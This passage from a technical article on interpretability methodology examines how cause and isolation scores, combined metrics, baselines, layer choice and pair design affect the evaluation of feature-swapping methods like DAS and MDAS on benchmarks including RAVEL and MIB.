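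| Timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Average | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

(Huang and colleagues' own table of these results prints isolation first and cause second, so their entry for DAS on country reads "30.1 83.8". Sun and colleagues print cause first. It is easy to get the comparison backwards when moving between the two papers.)

Ranking by cause alone would put DAS ahead of MDAS by 16 points, even though DAS trails by 38 points on isolation. Both differences hold in the same direction for all six attributes. Among the seven methods that Huang and colleagues tested on cities, DAS ranks first on cause and second to last on isolation, while MDAS ranks fourth on cause and first on isolation.

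The country feature is the clearest case. Swapping the DAS feature transfers the country 84% of the time, but the model then keeps the right answer about the city's other attributes only 30% of the time. Some of those successes come from pairs of cities that share the same value for that attribute. In this respect the DAS feature behaves more like a copy of the whole city than a representation of its country, so the 84% alone overstates how well the feature localizes the country.

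The wrong answers are often the source's answers, which suggests that the feature carries the other attributes and doesn't just disrupt the model. When Huang and colleagues swapped the DAS feature for continent, the timezone changed to the source's 62% of the time. (Most timezone names begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so these two are especially hard to keep apart.)

The lower cause scores of MDAS have two possible explanations. DAS may have used correlated attributes to push the output toward the right country, and MDAS could no longer use them. Or MDAS may have excluded directions that encode the language, even though they also encode the country. These scores alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the MDAS feature is cleaner but less complete, since it misses about a third of the country swaps.

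Better isolation doesn't always lower the cause score. For a Nobel laureate's country of birth, tested on new templates, DAS and MDAS have the same cause score, 72.8%, but their isolation scores are 37.1% and 86.6%. Someone who ran only the cause test would call these features equally good. Sun and colleagues' HyperDAS, which also chooses the tokens to swap, improved both scores. On cities with Llama3-8B, it scored 70.8% on cause and 93.9% on isolation, compared with 55.8% and 77.9% for MDAS.

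### Larger features

The researcher chooses how many directions a feature has. Huang and colleagues varied feature size for each method from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger features generally had higher cause scores and lower isolation scores.

We would expect this from the argument about sufficiency. A larger subspace can contain more of the target variable, including parts that a smaller one missed, but it can also contain more of other variables. Researchers who report only cause scores can therefore raise them by enlarging the feature, even though a larger feature shows less precisely where the concept is stored.

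*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for subspaces that a model shares across contexts. Copying such a subspace into a run on a corrupted prompt restored more of the model's performance as the number of dimensions grew. It also restored more than copying a random subspace of the same size, so the choice of directions mattered too. Judged by effect size alone, the largest subspaces would have looked best. But the subspaces with 2,048 dimensions matched each other much less well across contexts than smaller ones did, apparently because they included extra context-specific information.

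Reporting a feature's number of dimensions alongside its cause score helps, but it can't replace an isolation test. The directions at 15° and 30° in the plane both have one dimension, so this number can't distinguish them. A feature with many dimensions may still isolate a concept if the concept itself takes up many dimensions.

### Whether a model editor needs isolation

Someone who edits models might reply that isolation doesn't matter to them. They need a swap that changes the model's answer from "Europe" to "Asia", whether or not the same directions also hold the language.

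The cause test does support the claim needed for this purpose, which is that copying these directions at this layer makes the model give the source's answer on prompts like the tested ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) calls this kind of result evidence of "control". Steering means pushing a model's hidden state in some direction to change its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise treats successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but does not accept it alone as an explanation of the mechanism, because one intervention may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

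An experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* shows that an intervention can control a model's answers without explaining how the model computes them. Steering could improve a model's answers on shuffled prompts, but it did so by pushing the hidden state a long way in a direction imposed from outside, not by restoring the hidden state that the model would have had on the correct prompt. Replacing the last token's vector once with the actual vector from the correct prompt had less than 2% of the effect of intervening at all layers.

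Sun and colleagues worry that a powerful supervised method may inject new information into a model, so that its users edit the model while believing they are interpreting it. They therefore limited what HyperDAS could do during training and evaluation.

The editor's reply would also make it unnecessary to find a continent feature. If no output matters except the continent, swapping the full vector at a suitable layer would do. The reason to look for something smaller is that other outputs usually matter in practice, which is why editing benchmarks such as CounterFact include a neighborhood score. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling language models, defines a successful intervention as one that changes the behavior in the desired direction and leaves task-relevant behavior unchanged, so a high score on the target behavior is not enough to show that steering has succeeded.

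Edits that remove a harmful behavior give a further reason to distinguish control from localization. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a direction trained to suppress a behavior may do so by a route the network doesn't use for that behavior, so the network's own route could remain in place. They don't test this possibility, and they measure swaps rather than edits. But a cause score can't rule it out, because the score measures only the change in output.

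Editors who do check for side effects need a sound way to measure them. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an unedited model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, on 2,000 of the zsRE questions that editors use to check for side effects. The model's answer agreed with the stored answer on only about 33% of them. Even on those, the model's exact-match score was 0.5%, because exact match counts correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently. A low score after an edit may therefore not be caused by the edit.

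They propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit. RAVEL avoids much of the mismatch by keeping only entities and templates on which the model is already accurate. But its isolation score records only whether the top answer stays the same. A swap that cuts the model's probability for "French" from 90% to 50% passes as long as "French" remains the top answer.

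## Combining the two scores, and what doing nothing earns

Because either score can look good alone, benchmarks usually combine the two, as RAVEL does in its Disentangle score:

$$D(A, F) = \frac{1}{2}\big[\,\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) + \mathrm{Iso}(A, F)\,\big]$$

The score for an entity type is the average of $D$ over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five entity types. But a researcher can get about half the maximum score without finding anything.

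### Two ways to score half

Suppose a swap changes nothing, for example because the feature contains no directions. The model then gives its ordinary answer on every pair, which is nearly always right for isolation pairs and nearly always wrong for cause pairs. So the cause score is about 0, the isolation score is nearly 1, and their average, $D$, is about a half. An ideal full-vector swap scores 1 on cause and 0 on isolation, so its $D$ is also a half.

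Model errors lower these figures slightly, and shared values raise them. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without a swap and $m$ the share of cause pairs whose entities have the same value. If the two are unrelated, changing nothing earns about $am$ on cause and $a$ on isolation, so

$$D_{\text{no change}} \approx \frac{a\,(1 + m)}{2}$$

Llama2-7B's accuracy on RAVEL's filtered prompts averages 95.4% over the five entity types. An intervention that changes nothing would therefore score about half that, 47.7%, or more if some pairs share values.

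The full-vector swap averages 40.5% on new entities, which is below the score for changing nothing. Principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the coordinate system to follow the directions along which hidden vectors vary most, is also below it, at 39.5% according to Huang and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders score about the same as changing nothing, at 48.6%, and MDAS, the best method, reaches 60.1%.

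A score can fall below half because an output may match neither entity. Imagine a swap that treats all attributes alike. Whatever the prompt asks, the output takes the source's value with probability $t$, becomes something else with probability $o$, and otherwise keeps the base's value. Ignoring shared values, cause is $t$ and isolation is $1 - t - o$, so

$$D = \frac{t + (1 - t - o)}{2} = \frac{1 - o}{2}$$

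The transfer rate $t$ cancels out. A swap that copies everything 30% of the time gets the same score as one that copies everything every time, and only outputs that match neither entity lower the score. The full-vector result of 40.5% would correspond to $o = 19\%$. The model's own errors could explain about five of those 19 points. Much of the rest may come from swapping only the last token of a name, because the earlier tokens still carry the base entity's information and the model ends up with a mixture of the two entities.

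It helps to rewrite the score as a difference:

$$2D - 1 = \mathrm{Cause} - (1 - \mathrm{Iso})$$

The right-hand side is the share of successful transfers minus the share of off-target answers that the swap wrongly changes. For MDAS this is about 20 percentage points, which is a better guide to its success than the figure of 60%.

In MIOE, Zhang and colleagues keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, so changing nothing would score 100% on isolation and at least 50% overall. For the "instance of" relation on Qwen3-8B, the best sparse autoencoder and masking features score between 41% and 44%. For "subclass of", DAS scores 49.6% and only MDAS scores above 50%, at 51.3%. Even at their best layer, the features that scored below 50% made off-target answers wrong more often than they transferred the class.

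### High isolation with almost no cause

Differential binary masking (DBM) keeps the original coordinates and learns which neurons to swap. On the award year of new Nobel laureates, it scores 91.8% on isolation but 0.7% on cause, meaning the swap transferred the year in less than 1% of attempts. The two scores still average 46%.

This was the highest average of the seven methods on that attribute. PCA had the highest cause score, 22.7%, and the lowest average, 23%. Changing nothing would have scored an average of about 47%, higher than all seven methods.

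The way Huang and colleagues chose feature sizes may have contributed. For each method, they tried several settings and kept the one with the highest Disentangle score on validation data. If an attribute is hard to transfer, this rule favors the feature with the least effect. So the 0.7% doesn't show that masking can't transfer the award year. A larger mask might have transferred it 20% of the time with 40% isolation, but its average of 30% would have been lower than the nearly inert mask's. The multi-task version of DBM, which is also trained on isolation pairs, has roughly those scores.

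The cause score needs a baseline too. DBM scores 71.7% on cause and 92.6% on isolation for laureates' gender, but most laureates are men, so two random laureates usually have the same gender, and a mask that did nothing could have similar scores. The test pairs may not be random, though. For the size of physical objects, which has four possible values, DBM scores only 2.0% on cause. Random pairs would match at least a quarter of the time, so the test pairs apparently have different sizes. If the gender pairs also differ, the mask did find gender. A no-change baseline would settle the question, but Huang and colleagues report a full-vector baseline instead.

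### Harmonic mean and minimum

One remedy is to use an average that is low whenever either score is low. The harmonic mean is $2CI/(C + I)$, where $C$ is cause and $I$ is isolation. It is zero if either score is zero, and never more than twice the smaller one. The minimum is stricter still. Here are the three on the same results, in percent, all for new entities:

| Swap | Cause | Isolation | Plain average | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
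| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change (ideal) | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Full vector (ideal) | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| DBM, award year | 0.7 | 91.8 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-task DBM, award year | 19.3 | 40.8 | 30 | 26 | 19 |
| DAS, country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57 | 44 | 30 |
| MDAS, country | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74 | 73 | 66 |

The harmonic mean and the minimum reverse the order of the two award-year features. The choice makes little difference for the MDAS country feature, whose scores are closer together.

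One practical advantage of the plain average is that the order of averaging doesn't matter. For MDAS on laureates, averaging each score over the five attributes first gives 34.0% on cause and 87.6% on isolation, whose harmonic mean is 49%. Taking the harmonic mean for each attribute and then averaging gives 42%. The plain average is 60.8% either way. A paper that uses the harmonic mean therefore has to specify the order.

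### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers in causal probing, a neighboring field, already use the harmonic mean. They train a classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a hidden vector, then use the probe to edit the vector so that it encodes a different value of that property. Canby, Davies and colleagues propose two measures that closely parallel cause and isolation in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties.

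They measure both with separately trained validation probes. Let $\hat{P}$ be the validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit, and $P^*$ the goal, which puts all the probability on the new value. For an off-target property, let $P$ and $P'$ be the probabilities before and after. With $\delta$ for total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability),

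$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*) \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(P', P)}{\max(1 - \min P,\; \max P)}$$

The denominator is the largest possible shift from $P$, so selectivity runs from 0 to 1. These measures, unlike RAVEL's scores, are graded, and they describe what a probe can read from the vector, not what the model outputs.

Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores "reliability". They chose this mean because an edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, much as a classifier that labels everything positive has perfect recall.

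Their experiments used BERT, an older language model, on sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target property was whether the subject is singular or plural, and the off-target property was the same for the noun just before the verb. At the last layer:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep (linear, sets a new value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
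| FGSM (non-linear, sets a new value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| INLP (linear, erases the value) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The plain average, added here for comparison, ranks the methods in the same order, but it gives INLP a score above one half even though INLP achieves only a third of the intended change. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

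A method that isolates nothing can still score above zero under a harmonic mean. Suppose the target and off-target properties each have two equally common values and vary independently. Swapping the full vector then transfers the target perfectly, and it leaves the off-target value unchanged in half of the pairs because both inputs already had the same value. The cause score is 1 and the isolation score is 0.5, so the harmonic mean is 0.67.

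### One balanced accuracy, or the full table

MIB reports a single interchange intervention accuracy, over a set in which half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute. This is equivalent to the plain average of the cause and isolation scores, so changing nothing again scores about 50%. MIB's mean accuracies for the full-vector swap are between 45% and 53% across two models and three attributes, even though the swap fails on isolation. For the country variable, DAS averages 57% on one model and 58% on the other, only 7 or 8 points above the score for changing nothing.

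It is impossible to tell from any of these single numbers which off-target attribute a feature disturbs. The country feature that overwrites only the language has an isolation score of 80%. If it also transferred the country perfectly, its plain average would be 90%, its harmonic mean 89%, and even the minimum of the two scores would be 80%.

A full table, with a column for each target and a row for each attribute it might affect, would make the failure obvious. Huang and colleagues publish such tables for cities, with 36 entries per method. Each entry is the share of swaps after which the output takes the source's value. Ideally, the diagonal entries would be high and the rest low. But an off-diagonal entry can also be low because the swap produced an answer that matches neither entity, so the table is best read with the isolation scores.

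### The best layer and the mean over layers

A feature's scores also depend on the layer where the researcher looks for it. For each method, Mueller and colleagues report both the mean accuracy over layers and the accuracy at the best layer. The two can rank methods in opposite orders. In one MIB task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers multiple-choice questions, and the target variable is the letter of the answer:

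| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 86 | 95 |
| DBM | 46 | 94 |
| Full vector | 35 | 99 |

The full-vector swap is the best method by one measure and the worst by the other. Near the end of the network, the last token's vector probably holds little besides the answer, so copying all of it works there. At most other layers, copying the whole vector also changes information that should stay the same.

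If the claim is that some layer holds the variable separately, the best layer's score is the relevant result. But the maximum of many noisy scores is biased upward. Suppose a swap has a true accuracy of 50% at each of 32 layers, and we test each layer on 50 pairs. The standard error is 7 points, and the highest of 32 independent results would be about 65% on average. With 1,000 pairs, it would be about 53%. Real layers share test pairs, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. Choosing the layer on validation data and scoring it on test data removes this bias.

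The mean has a different weakness, because it includes layers where the swap does very little. In MIOE, later layers often have strong isolation and very low cause scores. A layer where the swap has no effect gets a balanced accuracy of about 50%, so including such layers pulls the mean toward 50% for good and bad methods alike. MIB's mean also involves some selection, since Mueller and colleagues first choose the better token position at each layer.

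An improvement is more convincing when it shows up in both the mean and the best-layer score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. On the country variable in Llama-3.1 8B, an entry that adds a simple non-linear step to DAS raised the mean from 58% to 70% and the best layer from 64% to 79%.

### Choosing the feature size

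Feature size raises the same issue, and the selection rule can change the apparent trade-off. Zhang and colleagues list the best configurations by Disentangle score and, separately, by cause score. For DAS on "instance of" with Qwen3-8B, the best configuration by Disentangle score uses 1,024 directions at layer 17 and scores 59% on cause and 58% on isolation. The best by cause score uses 2,048 directions at layer 13 and scores four points higher on cause (63%) but fifteen points lower on isolation (43%).

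Averaging over sizes avoids picking a favorable one. MIB does this in its other track, which tests methods for finding circuits (the sets of components and connections that carry out a task). Mueller and colleagues score circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and take the area under the curve. This gives large circuits more weight, because those with more than half of the connections account for half of the horizontal range, while those with less than a tenth account for only a tenth. Canby and colleagues instead plot selectivity against completeness at every strength of edit, so readers can see the whole trade-off.

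### What to report

A paper should report the cause and isolation scores separately for each target attribute, along with any combined score. It should also include no-change and full-vector baselines on the same pairs, because shared values and model errors move both baselines away from their ideal scores. The share of outputs that match neither entity is also worth reporting, since it distinguishes a leak from general damage.

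Researchers should state the layer, token position and feature size, along with the rule and data they used to choose them. In their main text, Huang and colleagues say they take the highest score over all layers on the test splits, but their appendix gives layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else, with other settings chosen on validation data. These procedures could produce different scores, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which procedure produced it.

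## Pairs on which competing variables predict different outputs

A benchmark can test both cause and isolation with a single accuracy score if rival hypotheses about a feature predict different outputs on its pairs. MIB's causal variable track (Mueller et al.) works this way, scoring features by interchange intervention accuracy in all tasks but one. A feature that carries more than the intended variable loses points only if the benchmark includes pairs where the extra content would change the output.

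| Task | Target variables | Models | Directions in the DAS feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City facts from RAVEL | country, continent, language | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | an eighth of the hidden vector |
| Multiple-choice questions about colors | answer position, answer token | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 16 for position, half the vector for token |
| Grade-school science questions (ARC Easy) | answer position, answer token | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 16 for position, half the vector for token |
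| Two-digit addition | carry | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 16 |
| Indirect object identification | subject position, subject token | GPT-2 Small | 32 |

Mueller and colleagues keep an example only if the model, without a swap, answers the base prompt and all its source prompts correctly. This filter is stricter than RAVEL's. It also ensures that when the label is the base prompt's answer, a swap that changes nothing always gives the right output.

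### City facts

The city task uses three of RAVEL's attributes. Half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute. Each source prompt either asks about a different attribute from the base prompt or is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the source city.

With the continent as the target, two pairs are enough to separate four hypotheses about what the swapped part holds:

| Base prompt | Source prompt | Continent only (the label) | Everything about the city | The upcoming answer | Nothing |
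| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris is in the continent of" | "People in Tokyo speak" | Asia | Asia | Japanese | Europe |
| "People in Paris speak" | "Tokyo is in the continent of" | French | Japanese | Asia | French |

A feature that holds everything and a feature that holds nothing each match the label on one of the two pairs, so each scores 50%. A feature that holds the upcoming answer matches the label on neither pair, so it scores 0%. This is why the full-vector swap does badly at the last token in late layers, where the vector mostly holds the answer to the source's question.

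These are the accuracies in percent, first the mean over layers and then, in parentheses, the best layer:

| Target variable | Gemma-2, full vector | Gemma-2, DAS | Llama-3.1, full vector | Llama-3.1, DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent | 48 (62) | 75 (85) | 53 (62) | 75 (83) |
| Country | 49 (57) | 57 (67) | 47 (53) | 58 (64) |
| Language | 45 (56) | 62 (70) | 47 (57) | 63 (70) |

The full-vector swap's 62% for the continent probably doesn't show even modest success. If the city pairs are random, changing nothing would score at least 58% just because some pairs share a continent, and 62.5% if a quarter of them do. The full-vector mean of 48% on Gemma-2 is lower than either figure, so many of the swaps must produce an answer that is wrong for both cities or belongs to another question.

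DAS does find some signal on Gemma-2, where its mean of 75% is up to 17 points above the 58% level and its best layer, at 85%, is up to 27 points above it. Two random cities are less likely to share a country than a continent, so the level for the country is closer to 50%. Part of the gap between DAS's scores for the continent and the country may therefore come from the pairs rather than the features.

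A single accuracy also limits how far apart the cause and isolation scores can be. The two scores add up to twice the accuracy, and neither can exceed 100%, so an accuracy of 85% means each is at least 70%. An accuracy of 64%, the best for the country on Llama-3.1, means only that each is at least 28%. A feature could reach 64% by preserving all the other answers but transferring the country only 28% of the time, or by always transferring the country but damaging 72% of the other answers.

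The type of source prompt also matters. For the country attribute on Gemma-2, Mueller and colleagues found high DAS accuracy at layers 18 and 19 when the source prompt asked about an attribute. Accuracy was generally lower with Wikipedia sources, where swapping the full vector gave around 50% or less at both tokens tested, the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt. They consider Wikipedia sources the harder test because these sentences have no answer that could match the label by coincidence. The reported accuracy averages over both types, so it probably slightly overstates how well the feature works on neutral text.

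### Answer position and answer token

Researchers can use the city pairs to test whether a feature holds one fact or several. With the multiple-choice pairs, they can test which step of a computation it holds. In a typical question, the model is told that a box is brown and must pick the box's color from four options labelled with letters. Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that the model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. The causal model has one variable for the position and another for the letter, which they call the answer token.

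On an ordinary prompt the two variables always agree, since position 4 means the letter D. The pairs have to pull them apart. In one of the benchmark's examples, the base prompt has options A, B, C and D, with the correct color, pink, at D. The source prompt labels its options E, Z, F and L, with pink third. Without a swap the model outputs D. The two hypotheses then give different predictions:

1. If the swapped feature holds the answer position, it brings in "third". The model looks up the third letter in the base prompt and outputs C.
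2. If the feature holds the answer token, it brings in the letter F, and the model outputs F.

Either output would be hard to explain as an accident. C is the wrong answer to the base question and isn't an option in the source, and F is the right answer to the source question but isn't an option in the base.

The benchmark also includes sources that change only the position or only the letters. Applying the same rule to those gives:

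| Source prompt | Source's own answer | Label for answer position | Label for answer token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D, with pink third | C | C | C |
| E, Z, F, L, with pink fourth | L | D | L |
| E, Z, F, L, with pink third | F | C | F |

The first kind of source cannot distinguish answer position from answer token, because the expected output is C for both. The second kind can, but the model outputs D both when the swap changes the answer position and when it has no effect. Only the third kind has a different expected output for each of position, token and no change.

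If the three kinds count equally, a swap that does nothing scores 33% for the answer position, all from the second row, and a swap that copies the source's answer also scores 33%, all from the first row. For the answer token, the same two swaps score 0% and 100%. These scores differ from the 50% in the city task, so the same accuracy means different things for different variables.

Here are the results on the color questions, again with the best layer in parentheses:

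| Model | Position, full vector | Position, DAS | Token, full vector | Token, DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 | 44 (77) | 77 (93) | 61 (100) | 95 (97) |
| Llama-3.1 | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 77 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5 | 49 (99) | 78 (100) | 35 (99) | 86 (95) |

For the answer token, the full-vector swap at its best layer matches or beats DAS at its best layer on all three models. This doesn't show where the models keep the answer, because the swap is guaranteed to succeed at the last layer, as Mueller and colleagues point out in their appendix. After that layer, a transformer computes its next-token prediction only from the last token's hidden vector, so replacing the whole vector with the source's makes the model output whatever it outputs on the source prompt. That output always matches the label, because the label for the answer token is the source's own answer, as the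 table of labels shows, and the filter has already removed sources that the model gets wrong. The swap would succeed in any transformer that answers the questions correctly, including one that never represents an answer position.

The answer token has a cause test but no real isolation test, because it is the last step in the causal model and no pair has a label that lowers a feature's score for carrying information beyond the token.

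A similar shortcut is possible in early layers, because MIB also tests swaps at the token of the correct letter. In an early layer, the vector at that token still mostly encodes the letter, so replacing D's vector with F's is much like changing the pink option's letter to F in the prompt. A model that answers the edited prompt correctly would output F, which matches the label for the answer token. This may be why the full-vector swap has such high means for the answer token on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

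The answer position is a much better test. Copying the source's answer can't produce C when that answer is F, so a swap can score high only at a layer where the vector carries the position and the model hasn't yet looked up the letter. On Qwen-2.5, even the full-vector swap reaches 99% at its best layer, where the vector seems to influence the answer only through the position. On the other two models, the full-vector swap reaches only 77% and 68%, while DAS gets above 90% by selecting directions within the vector.

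DAS also narrows down where the position is encoded more than where the token is encoded. It reaches 93% for the position with only 16 directions, and 97% for the token with half of the hidden vector. Mueller and colleagues chose the larger size for the token, perhaps with good reason, because token embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens, occupy many dimensions.

The changes in accuracy across layers support the two-step account. On Gemma-2, the position is first present at the token of the correct letter and moves to the last token in the middle layers. The answer token appears at the last token in later layers. The causal model predicts this order, which doesn't depend on the guaranteed success at the end.

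The color task has only 50 questions in its public test set, according to Arad and colleagues, so differences of a few points mean little. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions in the same format, has 1,188 and shows a similar but weaker pattern. DAS reaches 88% on Gemma-2 and 84% on Llama-3.1 for the answer position, compared with 74% and 72% for the full-vector swap. For the answer token, the full-vector swap again reaches 100% on both models.

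The science results also cover only a selected set of questions. Gemma-2 answers only 55% of the ARC Easy prompts correctly when both the position and the letters change, so the filter must discard at least 45% of the examples that include such a source. It is not known whether the model uses the same two steps on the questions it gets wrong.

### The carry in two-digit addition

In the addition task, pairs that looked well controlled left several hypotheses tied. The target variable is the carried one from the earlier addition example. (In one place the main text sets the carry to 1 only if the ones digits sum to more than 10, which would miss sums of exactly 10.)

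Half of the pairs are random. The other half are meant to isolate the carry. As the appendix correctly describes, the source in these pairs introduces a carry when the base has none and removes it when the base has one. In the main text, however, Mueller and colleagues write that these sources "do not change the carry-the-one variable". Their example pairs 17+75 with 11+71, where the ones digits sum to 12 and 2, so the carry changes from 1 to 0.

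Nearly everything else stays the same. In another of the benchmark's examples, the base is 27+64 and the source is 21+60. Both have tens digits 2 and 6, and both answers end in 1. Only the carry differs, so the correct answers are 91 and 81. This design is sensible because a swap between two nearly identical inputs is less likely to change something by accident. The label also always requires a change in the output, so a swap that has no effect earns no credit.

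On these pairs, the swaps on Llama-3.1 appeared to work. The conference proceedings version of the paper concludes from both full-vector and DAS results that carry information emerges at the last token in the middle layers. But the appendix of the June 2025 revision by Mueller and colleagues identifies a confound, which is that the output's tens digit varies with the carry. When the carry goes from 1 to 0 and everything else stays fixed, the tens digit must go from 9 to 8. Swapping a feature that holds the answer's tens digit therefore produces 81 as reliably as swapping one that holds the carry.

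Copying the source's entire answer, not just its tens digit, also passes the test. The source shares the base's tens digits and the last digit of the base's answer, so the source's answer is always the same as the counterfactual label. As with the answer token in the multiple-choice task, a full-vector swap at the last layer must therefore succeed on these pairs whether or not the model ever computes a carry.

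Random pairs separate the hypotheses, as the earlier example with 17+25 and 30+47 shows:

| Base | Source | Carry (the label) | Tens digit of the output | Whole answer | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27+64 | 21+60 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 91 |
| 17+25 | 30+47 | 32 | 72 | 77 | 42 |

On the first pair, three different features produce the same output. On the second, the four hypotheses each predict a different output, and only a feature that acts as the carry can produce 32. The swaps failed on the random pairs, so the earlier success gives no reason to believe that the swapped feature is a carry variable.

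The overall scores partly hide this because they average the two kinds of pairs. About half of the random pairs have the same carry in base and source, so doing nothing is correct on about half of the random pairs and none of the carry-only pairs, which gives about 25% overall. Copying the whole answer is correct on all the carry-only pairs and almost none of the random ones, which gives about 50%.

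| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

On Llama-3.1, DAS averages 54%, barely above the score for copying the answer. Its best layer reaches 65%, but a feature could get this score with 100% on the carry-only pairs and 30% on the random pairs, where doing nothing would score about 50%. Arad and colleagues report that an entry to the 2025 competition also peaked at 65%.

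The Gemma-2 scores, which come from the revised paper, are close to the level for doing nothing. The proceedings version by Mueller and colleagues gives DAS a mean of 56% and a best-layer score of 69% on the same model, which would have made Gemma-2 look slightly better than Llama-3.1. Gemma-2 is awkward for this task because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, which is why Mueller and colleagues leave it out of the arithmetic task in MIB's other track.

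Mueller and colleagues allow for two explanations of these failures. The models may add numbers without computing a carry, or they may represent the carry in a non-linear way that directions can't capture. One non-linear candidate is an "onion" representation, which distinguishes values by the size of a vector instead of its direction. DAS would miss a carry represented this way even if the model used it for every sum.

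A different source would remove the confound and keep much of the control. If the base is still 27+64 but the source is 31+20, both answers still end in 1 and the carry still goes from 1 to 0. The source's answer is now 51, so copying the tens digit or the whole answer produces 51, while copying the carry produces 81. However, the two inputs now differ in their tens digits, so a failed swap has more possible causes. Holding everything else fixed makes a success easier to obtain, but with the earlier source it also made the success impossible to interpret.

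### Two signals behind one answer

In all the tasks so far, rival hypotheses predict different words or numbers. Indirect object identification needs a finer measure because its two variables make the same answer more or less likely. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject and appears twice.

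Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task, found four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that make the model less likely to repeat the subject. These heads carry two signals about which name to avoid, the subject's token ("John") and the subject's position (here, the second of the two names in the opening clause). Either signal alone would identify John.

MIB's sources flip the signals separately and together. Applied to the prompt above, the rule gives these sources:

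| Flipped | Source prompt | Subject token | Subject position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" | John | first |
| Token | "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | Mary | second |
| Both | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | Mary | first |

If the target is the position, the first source forms a cause pair with the base. The second forms an isolation pair, because it has the same position as the base. The third changes both variables, so a feature that also encodes the token will have too large an effect.

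But too large an effect may not change the output word. If one signal points to John and the other to Mary, the stronger one decides, and the model may still answer "Mary" after a successful swap of the weaker one. Mueller and colleagues therefore predict the difference between the logits of the two names. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They fit a linear model of this difference, which has the form

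$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{pos}}\,p + \beta_{\text{tok}}\,t$$

where $\Delta$ is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal agrees with the base prompt and −1 if it doesn't, and $t$ is the same for the token signal. Without a swap, both are 1. A clean swap of the position from the first source turns $p$ to −1 and lowers $\Delta$ by $2\beta_{\text{pos}}$. On the third source, a feature that also carries the token lowers it by a further $2\beta_{\text{tok}}$.

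The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual $\Delta$, so lower is better:

| Method | Subject position | Subject token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Full vector | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The full-vector baseline is stronger here than in the other tasks because a search selects which heads to swap. Of the four heads, the search assigned three to the position (heads 3 and 9 in layer 7 and head 6 in layer 8) and one to the token (head 10 in layer 8), so whole heads already separate the two signals to some extent. Selecting directions within the heads lowers the error by a further 10% for the position and 26% for the token. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that the two variables can be disentangled.

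The improvement is evidence of better separation, but the remaining error is large. A squared error of 2.20 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 logits, enough to change the odds between the two names by a factor of more than four. Some of this error would remain even with perfect features, because a linear model with two binary variables can't predict the exact logit difference for every sentence. The results don't include the linear model's error without a swap, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 2.20 comes from the features.

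They also don't include the error of a swap that changes nothing, which here depends on the strength of each signal. If the three kinds of source are equally common and the linear model is exact, such a swap has a squared error of $\tfrac{2}{3}(2\beta_{\text{pos}})^2$ for the position and $\tfrac{2}{3}(2\beta_{\text{tok}})^2$ for the token. When the signal is weak, a feature that carries no information therefore has a low error, just as it has a high accuracy in the city task because of shared values.

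## Features trained to pass both tests

MDAS uses cause pairs and isolation pairs together to learn which directions to swap, but the researcher still decides which token to swap and whether the feature should consist of directions. Other supervised methods handle these decisions differently, and some score higher.

### A subspace taken from a probe

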